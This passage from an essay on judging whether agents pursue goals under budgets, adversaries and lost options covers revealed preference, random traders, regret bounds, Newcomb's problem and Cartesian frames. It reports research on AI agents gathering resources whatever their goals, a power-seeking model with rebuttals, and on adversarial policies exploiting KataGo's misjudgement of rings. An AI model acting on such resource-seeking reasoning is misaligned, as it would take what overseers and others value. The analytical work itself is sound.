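An environment that is almost completely blocked causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent would average 15.00 cm by acting at random and 15.02 cm by using its capabilities fully, and it actually averages 15.01 cm. It scores 0.5, but an error of 0.01 cm in measuring its average would change the score to 0 or 1. An evaluator therefore needs more runs to tell whether an agent is doing its best when the agent's choices have less effect on its results.

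## Scarce resources

A limited budget usually rules out some outcomes and leaves the agent to choose among the rest, so even an agent with very little can choose well or badly. People on a budget tend to behave in orderly ways, such as buying less of something when its price rises. This may be because they pursue their goals sensibly, or because a budget would force the same pattern on anyone. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s.

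### Choosing well with little

Suppose an agent divides a budget B between two goods that each cost 1 per unit. If it buys x of one and y of the other, its utility is ln x + ln y. Its problem is:

maximise ln x + ln y, subject to x + y = B

Utility rises at the rate 1/x as the agent buys more of the first good, and at the rate 1/y as it buys more of the second. If x is smaller than y, the agent gains by shifting some spending to the first good. Utility is highest when x = y = B/2, where it equals 2 ln(B/2). This maximum rises at the rate 2/B as B grows. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the budget, meaning the value of one more unit to an agent that spends it optimally.

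An agent with a budget of 4 should buy 2 of each good, for a utility of 1.39, and an agent with 40 should buy 20 of each, for a utility of 5.99. The poorer agent gets less utility but optimises just as well, and both would get 1 on the capability-relative score. If another agent with 40 spends 1 on the first good and 39 on the second, its utility is 3.66. It is still better off than the poorer agent, although it chose much worse. An agent that chose optimally could have reached the same utility with a budget of about 12.5.

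This comparison is easy because we know the utility function. Usually we don't, and have to work it out from what the agent buys.

### What purchases reveal

A budget forces an agent to give up one thing for another, and so to show which it wants more. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to regard people's choices as the only secure basis for judgements about utility. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists say that the buyer has revealed a preference for the first.

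Purchases can also reveal that a buyer has no consistent preference. Suppose a buyer has an income of 10 to spend on two goods. When the prices are 1 and 2, the buyer chooses 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices change to 2 and 1, the buyer chooses (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

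Each time, the buyer could have bought the other bundle with 2 left to spend. If more of each good is always better, one purchase shows that the buyer prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and the other shows the opposite. No utility function that rises with both goods can explain both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that only contradictions of this kind, including longer ones that run through several bundles, can rule out a maximiser. If a finite list of purchases contains none, some utility function that rises with every good explains the whole list. Hal Varian later restated the condition in a form that is easy to check by computer. Afriat also proposed a way to measure how serious a contradiction is. We ignore any rejected bundle that costs more than a certain fraction of the buyer's spending, and lower that fraction until the contradiction disappears. Both rejected bundles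 here cost 8 out of 10, so the fraction is 0.8. Roughly, we can explain the purchases if we assume the buyer wastes up to a fifth of the budget.

John Wentworth applies similar reasoning to agents in general. Suppose someone pays $1 to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, $1 to swap that for anchovy, and $1 to swap back to pepperoni. They now have the same pizza and $3 less. Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility", because more is better and amounts add up. Measuring by such a resource makes it harder to invent a goal that fits whatever a system does. If the person minds losing money, the lost $3 rules out a consistent goal about toppings. They might still have some other goal, such as making as many swaps as possible. Wentworth leaves open how to recognise a resource in a world with unfamiliar physics, where nobody can tell in advance what functions as money.

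Wasting resources is stronger evidence that an agent lacks a goal than avoiding waste is that it has one. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that mathematicians have proved that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser must waste resources. It argues that the theorems people usually cite, including those of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, do not show this. An agent can easily avoid waste without having consistent preferences. For example, someone who refuses every trade never loses money by trading, even if they have no idea which of the goods they prefer.

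### Budgets that never cross

Some sets of budgets can't expose an inconsistent buyer. Suppose both prices stay at 1 while income rises from 4 to 6 to 8. An erratic buyer spends everything on the first good, then the second, then the first again, buying (4, 0), (0, 6) and (8, 0). At each income, the buyer could have afforded the earlier bundles but not the later ones. Every revealed preference therefore favours a more expensive bundle over a cheaper one, so the preferences can't contradict each other. The same is true of any set of budget lines that never cross, provided that the buyer always spends everything, so even someone who chose by rolling dice would pass as a perfect optimiser.

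When budget lines cross, such a buyer's purchases will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a buyer picks a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the table, with every point equally likely. On either line, a third of the points are bundles the buyer could also have afforded at the other prices. The purchases contradict each other only if both points are among these, which happens one time in nine. With ten such pairs of purchases, each checked separately, about 69% of random buyers would contradict themselves at least once. An observer who finds no contradiction therefore needs to work out how likely a random buyer was to produce one.

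### Becker's random buyers

The economist Gary Becker introduced this random buyer in 1962 to show that a market can look rational even if the people in it aren't. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six later experiments that instead use the random buyer as the alternative to rational choice.

Suppose a good costs 1 and each person has an income of 100. A buyer who chooses at random might buy any amount from 0 to 100, and so buys 50 on average. If the price doubles, nobody can afford more than 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls as the price rises, even though no buyer has thought about the price.

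These averages are exactly what the agent with utility ln x + ln y would buy. Peck (2006) shows why. If people spend an average share α of their income I on a good with price p, average demand is αI/p, however widely their individual shares vary. Someone maximising a standard type of utility function, such as ln x + ln y, would buy the same amount.

Individual buyers behave differently from the average. When the price doubles, one random buyer in four buys more. Peck (2018) recommends simulating such buyers on a spreadsheet to show students that the law of demand holds for the market even though some individuals violate it. With two goods and enough buyers, average purchases also avoid contradictions like the one in the table. At those prices, average purchases are (5, 2.5) and then (2.5, 5), and each bundle would cost 12.5 at the other set of prices, which is more than the buyers have.

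Sundstrom (2014) concludes that much of the economist's model of the consumer depends on shifts in the budget rather than on how people choose. He also warns against reading too much into Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". A downward-sloping demand curve doesn't mean that people are getting what they want. If we give the random buyers the utility function ln x + ln y and set both prices at 1, their average utility is 2 ln B − 2, while the highest possible is 2 ln B − 1.39. On average, random buyers do only as well as a utility-maximising buyer with 74% of their budget. The budget makes the two kinds of buyer look alike in market totals, but anyone who knew the utility function and saw individual purchases could tell them apart.

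Becker's argument also takes prices as given. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts an objection by the economist Israel Kirzner that this leaves some rationality in the model, because somebody has to set the prices that random buyers respond to.

### Random traders in an auction

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that set prices by making random offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers or accept them at any time. Each buyer had a value, the most the good was worth to it, and each seller had a cost. Some programs could offer any price in a wide range. For others, the market blocked bids above the buyer's value and offers to sell below the seller's cost. Gode and Sunder called this rule a budget constraint.

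They measured efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible. With unrestricted programs, prices were extremely volatile and efficiency was low, but the budget rule raised efficiency to nearly 100%. They concluded that a double auction is efficient largely because of its structure, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example of how this can happen. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three sellers who have the lowest costs. If all ten trade, the total gain is only 30 − 25 = 5, or 33% of the maximum.

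The budget rule alone doesn't prevent this poor result. A buyer who will pay at most 10 could trade with a seller who wants at least 9, a buyer at 8 with a seller at 7, and so on, and nobody would lose. But a buyer who bids at random up to 10 bids 5 on average, while one with a limit of 2 averages 1. In a double auction, only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment, so the keenest buyers and cheapest sellers tend to trade first. After that, the remaining buyers will pay at most 4 and the remaining sellers want at least 7, so trading stops, whereas unrestricted programs might carry on trading at a loss.

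Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the rule is a budget. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that a budget limits buyers to the cash they have, whereas the rule limits them to what the good is worth to them. A buyer with 20 in cash who values the good at 10 could afford to bid 15, but the rule forbids it. To enforce this in a real market, the organisers would have to find out how much each buyer valued the good and confiscate any cash above that amount. They conclude that the rule describes rational traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Tubaro agrees that the rule describes the traders more than the market, but notes that avoiding losses is much less demanding than maximising gains. She adds that traders with several units had to trade the most profitable one first, which is another sensible habit that the auction's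 rules don't impose.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settled down. In their simulations of the random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. The random traders' prices tend to vary less towards the end of a period, because the keenest traders have left, but they vary widely again when the next period begins. Programs that learned from earlier offers which prices others were likely to accept had a median of 1.74, almost the same as people.

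*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the original results, but finds that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder himself takes the more qualified position that some market outcomes hardly depend on traders' intelligence, while others do. This seems right for his own experiment, where traders need to do little more than refuse to make losses for the market to be efficient, but must learn something for prices to be stable.

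### A forager with simple rules

An agent can also look competent because its environment is forgiving. In 1956 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described an organism that needs only food and lives on a branching network of paths, with food at a few junctions. It can see a few moves ahead and can survive a limited number of moves between meals. When hungry, it wanders at random until it sees food and then takes the shortest path there. Otherwise it can rest.

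Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, each junction leads to ten others, and the organism can see three moves ahead. Each move brings 10³ = 1,000 new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them has food is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. If the organism can survive 100 moves without eating and may need three of them to reach the food, it has about 97 chances to spot some. The probability that it starves is therefore 0.905^97, or about 6 in 100,000.

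With odds like these, the organism would gain almost nothing from a utility function or an elaborate plan, and its simple rules may even be bounded-optimal for a small brain. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) develop Simon's idea into a view of rationality as a fit between the mind and its environment. They study simple rules of thumb that work because of how information is arranged where people use them.

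An organism can become poorly suited to its environment without changing. If food becomes ten times rarer, the chance of starving before the next meal rises from 6 in 100,000 to 38%. If the organism could then see four moves ahead instead of three, the chance would fall back to about 7 in 100,000. Judging the organism only by whether it survives would therefore reveal as much about the food supply and its eyesight as about how it chooses.

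An organism's choices are more informative once it can see food. Suppose the nearest food is three moves away and the organism has just enough energy to reach it. If it heads straight for the food, it always eats, whereas an organism that picked paths at random would eat one time in 1,000. If it has enough energy for only two moves, it starves whatever it does. Its choices then have no effect on whether it eats, so MEG for eating is zero and the capability-relative score is undefined. Scarcer food, like a harder maze, makes success stronger evidence of a goal, but only while success is still possible.

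An agent with very few resources can still have a choice. The buyer with utility ln x + ln y can divide even a tiny budget well or badly, and dividing it at random lowers average utility by the same 0.61 at every level of income. The organism loses its choice because it needs a minimum number of moves to get a meal, and making fewer gets it no food at all.

### Budgets that an agent can enlarge

So far the agent has had only the resources it was given, but many agents can gather more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model such an agent in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to test the claim that capable AI systems would have reasons to gather resources whatever their final goals are.

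The model divides the world into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. The agent always follows the best strategy available.

They illustrate the model with a world made of bits. The agent can burn any bit that is 0 or 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to switch a 0 to a 1 or back. Suppose region A contains 0, 0, 0 and region B contains 1, 0, 1. The agent values each 1 in A at one point, doesn't care about B, and starts with no energy. If it leaves B alone, it can burn one bit of A to switch another, and score 1. If it burns all three bits of B, it can switch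 every bit of A to 1 and score 3.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. Suppose the agent can take resources from a region it doesn't care about without any permanent loss, and that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make to its score. If each 1 in B were worth half a point, the state of B could change the score by at most 1.5 points, less than the 2 points the agent gains by burning it. If each were worth two points, the best strategy would be to keep the 1s in B and burn a bit of A to turn B's zero into another 1.

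An agent burning B can look blocked, like the mouse that takes a detour round a wall, because nothing it values has changed yet. An agent may also have a good reason to stop gathering resources. For the buyer with utility ln x + ln y and budget B, another unit of budget is worth 2/B. If the effort of gathering a unit lowers utility by 0.1, the buyer should stop gathering when B reaches 20. An agent with no resources may be unable to start, even though more resources would help it most. In the general model, the only action guaranteed to such an agent is halting. In the world of bits, the agent can start from nothing because burning needs no energy, but it can do nothing if every bit is already X.

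Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistically good at finding the best strategy, and that they model it as separate from its environment. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that an agent will pursue resources just because they would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem allows for this if the agent cares enough about what taking the resources would damage. So an agent that leaves useful resources untouched may still be an optimiser, because its goal may include leaving them there.

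Gathering resources also reveals less about an agent's goal than spending them. An agent that wanted ones in a third region would burn B just as readily as an agent that wanted them in A. To tell which goal it had, an observer would have to see where the agent spent the energy.

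## Adversaries

An adversary interferes with an agent because of what the agent wants, unlike a small budget, which limits the agent whatever it wants. People disagree about whether losing to an adversary should count against the agent. Shimi thinks AlphaGo would still be aiming to win even if it lost every game to AlphaZero, and few people would call a chess player aimless for losing to a grandmaster. It is harder to excuse an agent that a novice can beat with the same trick every time. The answer also depends largely on what the adversary knows. It may know nothing about the agent, know the agent's policy in advance, or see each action before responding.

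### Interference that ignores the agent

Suppose the mouse smells which side the cheese is on and picks a side, and then the cheese switches sides with a fixed probability. A faulty mechanism could do this, so it is barely an adversary, but it gives us a baseline for the others. If the probability is 0.4, a mouse that heads for the smell gets the cheese 60% of the time, one that picks a side at random gets it 50% of the time, and one that flees the smell gets it 40% of the time.

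| Chance of switching | Success when following the smell | Best possible success | MEG (nats) | Capability-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 0.69 | −1 |

With a switching probability of 0.4, MEG stays at 0.69 because following the smell is still the best policy, so the goal of getting cheese still predicts every move. The capability-relative score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1. A clumsier mouse that heads for the smell 80% of the time eats on 80% of days without the switching and 56% with it, but its MEG is 0.19 and its capability-relative score is 0.6 in both cases. Both mice get less cheese because of the switching, but neither score falls. Yudkowsky's measure falls from an average of 1 bit to 0.6 for the mouse that always follows the smell.

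When the chance of switching is 0.5, the mouse's choice no longer affects whether it eats, so MEG is zero and the capability-relative score becomes zero divided by zero. The drop is sudden, since at 0.499 MEG would still be 0.69, although following the smell would succeed only 50.1% of the time. An observer who only counted meals would need about a million trials to put that success rate two standard errors above chance. An observer who knew how the cheese moved could learn much more from a few of the mouse's choices.

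At 0.6, following the smell is the worst policy available. MacDermott and colleagues use an unsigned score, so MEG returns to 0.69 even though the mouse now does worse than chance. With the negative sign they mention as an option, it would be −0.69. We can't tell from either score whether the mouse dislikes cheese or hasn't noticed the switching. More attempts should help. After 100, the mouse will have eaten about 40 times, two standard errors below chance, and a mouse that wants cheese and can learn should start to move away from the smell. Giving the mouse a capability-relative score of −1 means assuming that it can learn to do this.

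### An opponent that knows the policy

Now suppose there is no smell, and a cat hides the cheese before the mouse moves. The cat knows the mouse's policy but can't predict the result of a random choice. If the mouse goes left with probability p, the cat hides the cheese on the side the mouse is less likely to visit, so the mouse eats with probability min(p, 1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2. The mouse therefore does best by tossing a coin, which gets it the cheese half the time, while a mouse that always goes left never eats.

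MEG is zero for the coin toss, because a uniform guess predicts it as well as anything can. The capability-relative score is again undefined, since random action is the best policy. Unlike in the sealed box, a policy can do worse than random here, because the cat changes its hiding place to suit the policy. The mouse that always goes left does much worse than random, and its capability-relative score would be −0.5 divided by zero.

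A mouse that has worked out the best reply to the cat therefore looks exactly like a mouse with no goal. An experimenter could tell them apart by making the cheese worth more on one side. Suppose it is worth 3 if the cat hides it on the left and 1 if it hides it on the right. If the mouse looks left with probability p, it averages 3p when the cheese is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, and the cat will choose the side with the smaller average. The mouse does best when the two averages are equal, at p = 1/4, which guarantees it an average of 0.75. If it tossed a coin, the cat would hide the cheese on the right and the mouse would average 0.5.

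This mouse visits the more valuable side only one time in four, which would look perverse to anyone who didn't know about the cat. If we let the cat respond to each policy, the mouse's capability-relative score is (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5) = 1. But MEG takes the environment as given, and it can still be zero if the cat plays well. A cat that protects itself in the same way as the mouse hides the cheese on the left a quarter of the time. Going left then averages 3 × 1/4 and going right averages 1 × 3/4, so the mouse's choice doesn't affect its average and MEG can't detect its goal.

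### An opponent that reacts to the action

Suppose the mouse can smell the cheese again, but an opponent sees which way the mouse goes and always moves the cheese to the other side. The mouse never gets the cheese, whatever its policy. MEG is zero and the capability-relative score is undefined, as they are for the mouse in the sealed box.

The result changes if the opponent is sometimes too slow and moves the cheese on only 60% of the days when the mouse heads for it. A mouse that follows the smell then eats 40% of the time, one that flees never eats, and one that moves at random eats 20% of the time. Following the smell is the best policy, so the mouse scores 0.69 on MEG and 1 relative to its capability. When the cheese switched at random with probability 0.6, the same behaviour also succeeded 40% of the time, but the capability-relative score was −1. To judge the mouse, we need to know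 what would have happened if it had gone the other way.

The adversary in Dovetail's list of obstructive environments must work out what the agent wants before it can bring about the opposite. If it can learn this only from the agent's behaviour, the agent may be able to mislead it. Suppose an adversary watches the mouse for 10 days, decides whether it likes or dislikes cheese, and then forces the opposite of its apparent preference on it for the next 90. A mouse that likes cheese and heads straight for it eats on the first 10 days and gets none afterwards, while one that likes cheese but avoids it for the first 10 days eats on all of the last 90. The second mouse is a much better optimiser, but anyone who saw only the first 10 days would think it disliked cheese.

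### Regret and worst-case guarantees

Learning theorists study agents that face an opponent over many rounds, and they judge them by regret, the gap between what an agent obtained and what a stated comparison policy would have obtained. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the usual setting. In each of T rounds, the player chooses one of k actions, and the adversary has set a loss between 0 and 1 for each action. The player sees the loss for the action it took but not what the others would have cost. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the gambler's choice between slot machines. The usual comparison is with the best single action repeated in every round:

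regret = player's expected total loss − total loss of the best single action

Suppose the mouse takes a loss of 1 each time it misses the cheese, and the cheese is on the left on 6,000 days out of 10,000. If the mouse had always gone left, it would have missed the cheese 4,000 times. If it actually misses 4,200 times, its regret is the difference, 200.

A worst-case guarantee is a limit on regret that holds whatever losses the adversary chooses. A mouse with a deterministic policy can't have a useful one, because a cat that knows the policy can always put the cheese on the side the mouse won't choose, so that the mouse misses all 10,000 meals. One side must have held the cheese on at least 5,000 days, so the mouse's regret is at least 5,000.

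Randomising solves this problem. In 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published an algorithm called EXP3, which gives each action a weight and usually chooses actions in proportion to their weights. When it tries an action, it divides the result by the probability of having chosen that action, so that it doesn't underrate actions it seldom tries. It then raises or lowers the weight exponentially. Arora and colleagues give its guarantee as:

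regret ≤ √(7 T k ln k)

With two passages and 10,000 days, the limit is about 312 meals, or 3% of the total. Over a million days it is about 3,115, or 0.3%. Over the first nine days it is more than nine meals, so it guarantees nothing. The limit holds however the cat chooses, but it is only useful over many days.

Low regret means little if the policy used for comparison does badly. If the cheese alternates between left and right, always going left finds it only half the time, so a mouse that also finds it half the time has no regret, even though a mouse that noticed the pattern would find it every time. If there is never any cheese, every policy has zero regret, including never moving.

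### Regret against an opponent that adapts

Arora and colleagues point out a deeper problem with the usual definition of regret when the adversary reacts to earlier actions. The definition supposes that the player took different actions but the adversary still reacted to the original ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise holds that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

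For example, suppose a cook leaves food out each night according to how the mouse behaved the night before. After a night of nibbling, the mouse gets 3 units if it nibbles and 4 if it gorges. After a night of gorging, it gets nothing if it nibbles and 1 unit if it gorges. A mouse that always nibbles gets 3 units a night, while one that always gorges soon gets only 1. On any night, though, gorging yields one unit more than nibbling. The usual definition therefore gives the nibbling mouse a regret of 1 a night and the gorging mouse none, although the gorging mouse eats a third as much.

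Arora and colleagues define policy regret to correct this. They compare the player's loss with the loss it would have had by following the other sequence from the start, with the adversary reacting to that sequence instead. The gorging mouse then has a policy regret of about 2 units a night and the nibbling mouse has none.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the mouse goes left on the first day with probability 1/2. A cat could let it eat that day whichever way it goes, then withhold cheese forever if it went left, or let it eat every day if it went right. Over 10,000 days the mouse misses about 5,000 meals on average, while a mouse that always went right would miss none. The mouse's regret in the usual sense is still zero, because nothing it does after the first day makes any difference. More generally, a player with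 k possible actions must choose at least one of them with probability 1/k or more on the first day, and an adversary can punish that action.

Another of their adversaries copies EXP3's calculations and, in each round, sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. EXP3 keeps moving away from whichever action it is most likely to choose and ends up choosing almost uniformly, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A simpler player that always chose the same action would do far better, because the adversary is designed for EXP3. As that action's losses accumulated, the copied calculations would lower its probability and therefore its loss.

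A guarantee becomes possible if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give EXP3 the average loss at the end. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary is reacting only to the current action, so the average mostly reflects what that action would bring if the player kept to it. Apart from smaller terms, policy regret is then at most:

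(m + 1) (7 k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With two passages, 10,000 days and a cat that remembers only yesterday, each batch lasts about 10 days and the limit is about 2,000 meals, or 20% of the total. Over a million days, that share falls to about 4%. Arora and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce these figures. The guarantee also compares the mouse only with mice that always use the same passage, so it would be of little use against a cat that rewarded variety.

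### Environments that reward irrationality

Philosophers have a related dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

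In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended taking both boxes. The closed box is already full or empty when you choose, so taking the open box adds $1,000 either way. They concluded that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality. To support this, they imagined people who see what is in the closed box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Almost everyone who finds the million leaves the $1,000 behind, because the predictor gives the million only to people it expects to do so. Gibbard and Harper still thought it plainly irrational to refuse the extra money after finding the million.

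David Lewis took the same side in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), whose title is the question that one-boxers put to two-boxers. He answered that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Two-boxers never turned down a million, because their closed box was already empty when they chose, and $1,000 was the most they could get. On this account, their poverty results from their situation and doesn't show that they chose badly.

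In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. They consider a problem fair, roughly, if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. A benefactor who paid only people who chose by alphabetical order would be unfair, and failing to get that payment wouldn't show that anyone else had chosen badly. But they think persistently losing on a fair problem counts against a decision theory. They recommend that an agent choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure is run, including in the predictor's model of the agent.

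Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that this idea of fairness is hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a particular agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on actions, but the original agent always loses and others may win. The environment that Leike and Hutter built to defeat AIXI works similarly, giving no reward after the first action that AIXI would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare the agent's result with how others would do against copies of themselves, but they know of no general way to translate one problem into the other.

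The two notions of regret favour opposite choices when the predictor is never wrong. If we hold its prediction fixed, a two-boxer has no regret and a one-boxer's regret is $1,000. If we let the prediction change with the choice, the two-boxer's regret is $999,000 and the one-boxer has none. Lewis counts a poor result against an agent only if it had a better option when it chose. Yudkowsky and Soares also count it if the agent would have done better by being disposed to choose differently. The second standard seems more useful to someone designing an agent, who can still change its disposition. It is less clear that this standard should settle whether an agent with a fixed disposition did its best.

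### KataGo and the adversaries that beat it

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to defeat it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead before it plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained other programs purely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of it and could query its network to anticipate its replies, much like the cat that knows the mouse's policy.

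Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. They then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often did not fall until one move before the capture.

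The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone.

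KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended version that searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), after KataGo had trained with it for longer. A newly trained adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version, searching 512 positions per move, in 91% of games with a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

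Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, training KataGo against each new adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions the same adversary won only 4%, so the defence helped. Wu had suspected that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. In a third attempt, Tseng and colleagues replaced this network with a transformer, but the new program still lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary. They now suspect that the weakness comes from the training process, in which the program plays only against itself.

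KataGo kept searching for winning moves in the games it lost, so these losses don't show that it stopped optimising. More search made it harder to beat, though the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo misjudged rings of stones, so it chose moves that would have made sense if its estimates had been right. In this respect it resembles Alice, who destroys paintings because everyone has told her that the button creates them.

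KataGo loses to the adversary almost entirely because of its own play, not because of the environment. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so the best possible policy would win almost every game, but KataGo wins only about 3%. Comparing KataGo only with policies that its network can carry out would excuse a blunder that human beginners can learn to avoid.

KataGo's competence seems to have been narrower than people had believed. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* rejects that label altogether. A comment on that post suggests why the weakness might persist. Large rings that are in real danger probably occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning to judge them may improve a network's play too little to justify the capacity required. If so, KataGo could be close to the best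 program for the games it met in training and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that steers it towards these rare positions.

KataGo's network doesn't change between games, which makes this worse because it can lose in the same way a thousand times. A player that used even a simple learning rule like EXP3 would move away from a strategy that kept losing. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Over their nine rounds of training, the adversaries needed 18 times as much computing power as the defender, so faster ways of finding attacks might allow a defender to learn from many more of them.

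KataGo's more recent defeat had a different cause, a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone advantage at the start of each game. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and played calmly for territory. KataGo was therefore in an unfavourable environment from the first move, though some analysts had thought Shin might need as many as six stones for an even contest. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

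Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This may be because KataGo learns to estimate its chance of winning from games against itself, and a reckless move usually fails against an equally strong opponent. The same move could be the best chance left against a human who might miscalculate. So while it was losing to Shin, KataGo may have been choosing moves that would have been good against another KataGo.

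## Unavailable actions and irreversible mistakes

How we judge an agent can depend on whether we compare its action with the best available one or the best imaginable one, and on the point in time at which we assess what was available. A commuter who takes the bus during a rail strike and arrives an hour late may have chosen the best bus, though a train would have been faster. If the trains are running but she oversleeps and misses the last one, the bus is again her best option once she reaches the station, but few people would excuse her for being late.

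### What an agent can ensure

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides, describes an agent's options without assigning it a goal. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each act the agent can choose, a column for each state the environment might be in, and the resulting world in each cell. In Garrabrant's example, an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the day is either rainy or sunny.

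| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An agent can ensure something if at least one row makes it true in every column. This agent can ensure that it stays dry, because carrying an umbrella keeps it dry in both kinds of weather. It can't ensure that it gets wet, because getting wet also requires rain.

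If someone steals the umbrella, we delete the top row. The agent can no longer ensure that it stays dry, only that it has no umbrella. Of the 16 possible sets of the four worlds, the number that the agent can ensure falls from seven to four. Garrabrant says that an agent controls something if it can both ensure it and prevent it. The agent controlled whether it had an umbrella before the theft, but now controls nothing because it has only one row.

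Control is a demanding standard. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row contains the meteor, so the agent controls nothing, even though it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes. The table contains no probabilities, so this holds however unlikely the meteor is.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, give a numerical example. A driver values the highway at 5 in any weather, and the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, which raises the value she can guarantee from 5 to 6. But if she knows the day will be sunny, losing the country road leaves her no worse off, because she would take the seaside road anyway.

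Garrabrant and colleagues call deleting rows "committing", because an agent can also give up options by choice. A driver who has sworn never to use the country road has the same table as one who finds it closed. The table shows what each driver can do now, but not whether she is responsible for having fewer options.

### The mouse and the shut door

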